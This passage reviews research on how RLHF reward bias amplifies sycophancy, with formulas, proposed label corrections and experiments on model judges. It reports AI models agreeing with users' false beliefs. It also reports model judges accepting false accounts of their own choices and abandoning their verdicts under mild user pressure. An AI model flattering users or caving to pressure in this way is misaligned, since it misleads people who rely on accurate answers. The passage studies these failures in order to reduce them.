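A preference for answers that agree with the user can also enter the reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out exactly when training then makes the problem worse. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with that belief and those that correct it.

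Let q be the chance that the starting model agrees. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, weighted by how often the starting model gives each one, and m₀ the same average over the correcting answers. Then

Z = q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₀,

and the trained model agrees with probability q·m₁/Z. Subtracting q gives the change:

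q·m₁/Z − q = q(m₁ − Z)/Z = q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Everything on the right is positive except possibly m₁ − m₀, so training makes agreement more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the β here, so their formulas look slightly different.)

A small bias in the labels can have a large effect. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time, and raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 55 percent of the time, which is a score gap of 0.2. With β at 0.1, m₁ is e² ≈ 7.4 times m₀, and the trained model agrees 65 percent of the time. Because of the factor q(1 − q), a starting model that almost never agrees with a false belief will change much less.

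When training is light and β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the condition becomes a comparison of average rewards. When training is stronger and β is smaller, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 95 percent of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5 percent, the most charming, score 1.5. With β at 1, training makes agreement rarer. With β at 0.1, training favors the charming answers so strongly that the model agrees almost every time.

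To connect this condition to the labels, Shapira and colleagues consider pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. For each pair, they convert the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer into log-odds, then average over the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, a positive average means that agreeing answers get a higher average reward. If it fits imperfectly, this still holds when the average is large enough compared with the model's errors.

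The effect of light training depends on how strongly raters prefer each answer, as well as which answer usually wins. If raters choose agreement 55 percent of the time in nine pairs but only 5 percent of the time in the tenth pair, agreement wins nine pairs out of ten. But its average log-odds are −0.11, so light training would make it less common.

The researchers then looked for this bias in public reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average reward. Selecting the highest-reward answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

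These reward models therefore favored correction on most prompts. The test also used answers that a model wrote under instructions to agree or correct, whereas the theorem concerns the answers a starting model would give on its own. The test didn't measure the raters' choices either, so the higher scores for agreement could partly come from errors in learning the reward.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the mistaken belief. Their theory gives a reason to take John Schulman's question about such raters seriously, but they haven't tested this idea. A developer could test it by having people judge pairs of answers to their own prompts and having an independent group judge the same pairs.

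### What each correction needs to know

Developers can try to correct labels after collecting them, but every method needs some information about the errors that the labels don't contain. For random errors, the simplest correction builds the error rate into the loss:

L = −log[ (1 − 2ε) · σ(r_w − r_l) + ε ],

where r_w and r_l are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. If ε is 0.2 and 68 percent of labels favor A, the best fit is a gap of 1.39, which corresponds to the 80 percent of raters who really prefer A.

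This works only if the developer has the right ε. The same labels would imply that 72.5 percent prefer A if ε were 0.1, and 95 percent if it were 0.3. Developers can estimate ε with test questions that have obvious answers. Raters who get 20 percent of these wrong probably err at least that often on other pairs, and may err more often on difficult ones. Wu objects that noise-corrected losses, including a robust form of DPO, assume a pattern of errors that developers can identify, whereas errors caused by wording or layout have their own structure.

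Correcting for random error can make a consistent error worse. In the earlier example, a preference for longer answers reduced the better answer's share to 45 percent. If the developer assumes that 20 percent of those labels are random mistakes, the correction lowers the share to 42 percent, further from the true value.

Another option is to give each rater separate parameters, such as a noise scale and a preference for length. This requires knowing which labels came from the same person and having enough labels from each. The model can then distinguish careless raters from careful ones, or identify someone who likes length more than the others do. But comparing raters can't reveal a mistake they all make. If every rater adds 0.4 to the longer answer, the fit can include that 0.4 in the scores of all longer answers without changing any predicted choice.

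Weighting labels by confidence works only if confident raters are right more often. Suppose 60 raters choose a plain, accurate answer and 40 choose a polished answer with an error, and that 24 of the first group and 32 of the second are confident. The accurate answer gets 60 percent of all the labels, but the polished one gets 57 percent of the confident labels. Confidence weights would help when unsure raters are guessing, but they would do harm when fluent writing makes raters both confident and wrong.

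Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting labels from raters who have no preference, but redesigning the question or fixing the form when the question produced the answer. Treating the two cases differently is more sensible than using a single weighting rule, but it depends on repeat and rewording tests, which most datasets lack.

Correcting for a known feature, such as length, also means deciding how much of its effect is a mistake. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tests a crude correction that gives less weight to training pairs in which the longer answer won and more to pairs in which it lost. The retrained reward model did better on the hard cases in RM-Bench, a test of reward models, but worse on easy cases and on unfamiliar data. These losses were much larger than with the paper's main method, which reweights pairs using more than length. The researchers matched the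 strength of the length correction to that method instead of tuning it, so a gentler correction might have done better.

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making it worse. They subtract

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

from the reward of every agreeing answer when m₁ is larger than m₀, and nothing otherwise. In the example where agreement rose from 20 to 65 percent, λ is 0.2 and agreement returns to 20 percent. Among all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

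The penalty requires a detector that recognizes agreement, even when an answer endorses a belief only by leaving out the evidence against it. During training, the model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The developer also has to know which of the users' beliefs are false, because penalizing agreement with true ones would teach the model to contradict people who are right. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy, but they haven't tested their own minimal version.

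### Model judges as substitutes

Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to consider feedback from explicit rules or from models, which might avoid the biases of human raters. Wu tested whether 15 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, would be more reliable judges than people in one respect. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice. Wu then either calmly told the model that it had chosen the answer it had rejected, or correctly named its choice but urged it to reconsider.

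Nine of the 15 models accepted the false account of their choice in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six did so in 4 to 33 percent. That is much better than the human participants, who failed to notice 91 percent of swaps, but the models still had their own explanations in their context. When Wu had them answer with only a letter at first, acceptance rose significantly in four models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5 to 51.7 percent.

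Mild pressure was far more effective. Among the 13 models with valid data, the median model abandoned its choice 91.4 percent of the time after a user said that the other answer was much better. A coding error invalidated the data for the other two models in this condition.

These failures don't mean that most of a model's labels are wrong, because in ordinary labeling the model gives one verdict and nobody argues with it. They matter more if the model discusses its verdict or sees someone else's opinion first. Wu also reports that models gave in more often on "weak" preferences, but he counted a preference as weak when it disagreed with the human label, which is a poor measure of the model's certainty.

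Errors that judges share are a bigger problem. If five raters are each wrong 20 percent of the time, their majority is wrong about 6 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20 percent of the time when they all make the same errors. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that models labeling text agreed more with one another than with human labels, by more than random variation could explain. The study concerned text labels rather than preferences, but it suggests that adding model judges may do little to correct their errors.

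Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether the training that makes a model write predictably also makes it favor predictable writing when it judges. At every stage of training, models from the OLMo-2 and Zephyr families judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. When the models were asked which story was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point. The data can't rule out growth of up to about 5 points on pairs with a very large difference in predictability.

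This is good news about two small models, but it only concerns growth during post-training. The OLMo-2 base model already leaned slightly toward predictable stories, and Nik Khah and Bahreini cite other research which found that finished models score predictable text higher than people do. The two stories in each pair also came from different stages of training. Since training makes stories more predictable, the results can't show whether a judge responded to predictability or to something else that training had changed.

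To separate predictability from quality, they tried to produce stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. Raising the randomness of the writing made the stories less predictable, but it also made some of them incoherent. In one, a character asks how a river can be missing from a map that has just shown it. The two researchers, who didn't know which story was which, preferred the more predictable one in six of eight pairs. Some of what looks like typicality bias in human labels may therefore be a reasonable dislike of stories that don't make sense.

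Training did strengthen other biases. When asked which story was more creative, the judges in both families favored longer stories more strongly after training, and their choices depended more on the order of the two stories. On the same question, both base models usually preferred a story to the same words in random order, but none of the trained models did so reliably, and one Zephyr model chose the scrambled version 87 percent of the time. Every model passed this test when asked which was "better" instead.

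A developer can check a model judge for such failures more thoroughly than a human rater, who gets tired and may remember the first showing. The developer can give the judge the same pair in both orders, with and without padding, and under several wordings of the question. The scrambled-story check took only 60 pairs per judge. Some failures need their own test. The same judges passed the scrambled-story check when the question used the word "better", but they did little better than chance at detecting that a story had been written for a different prompt. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers almost always caught that mismatch.
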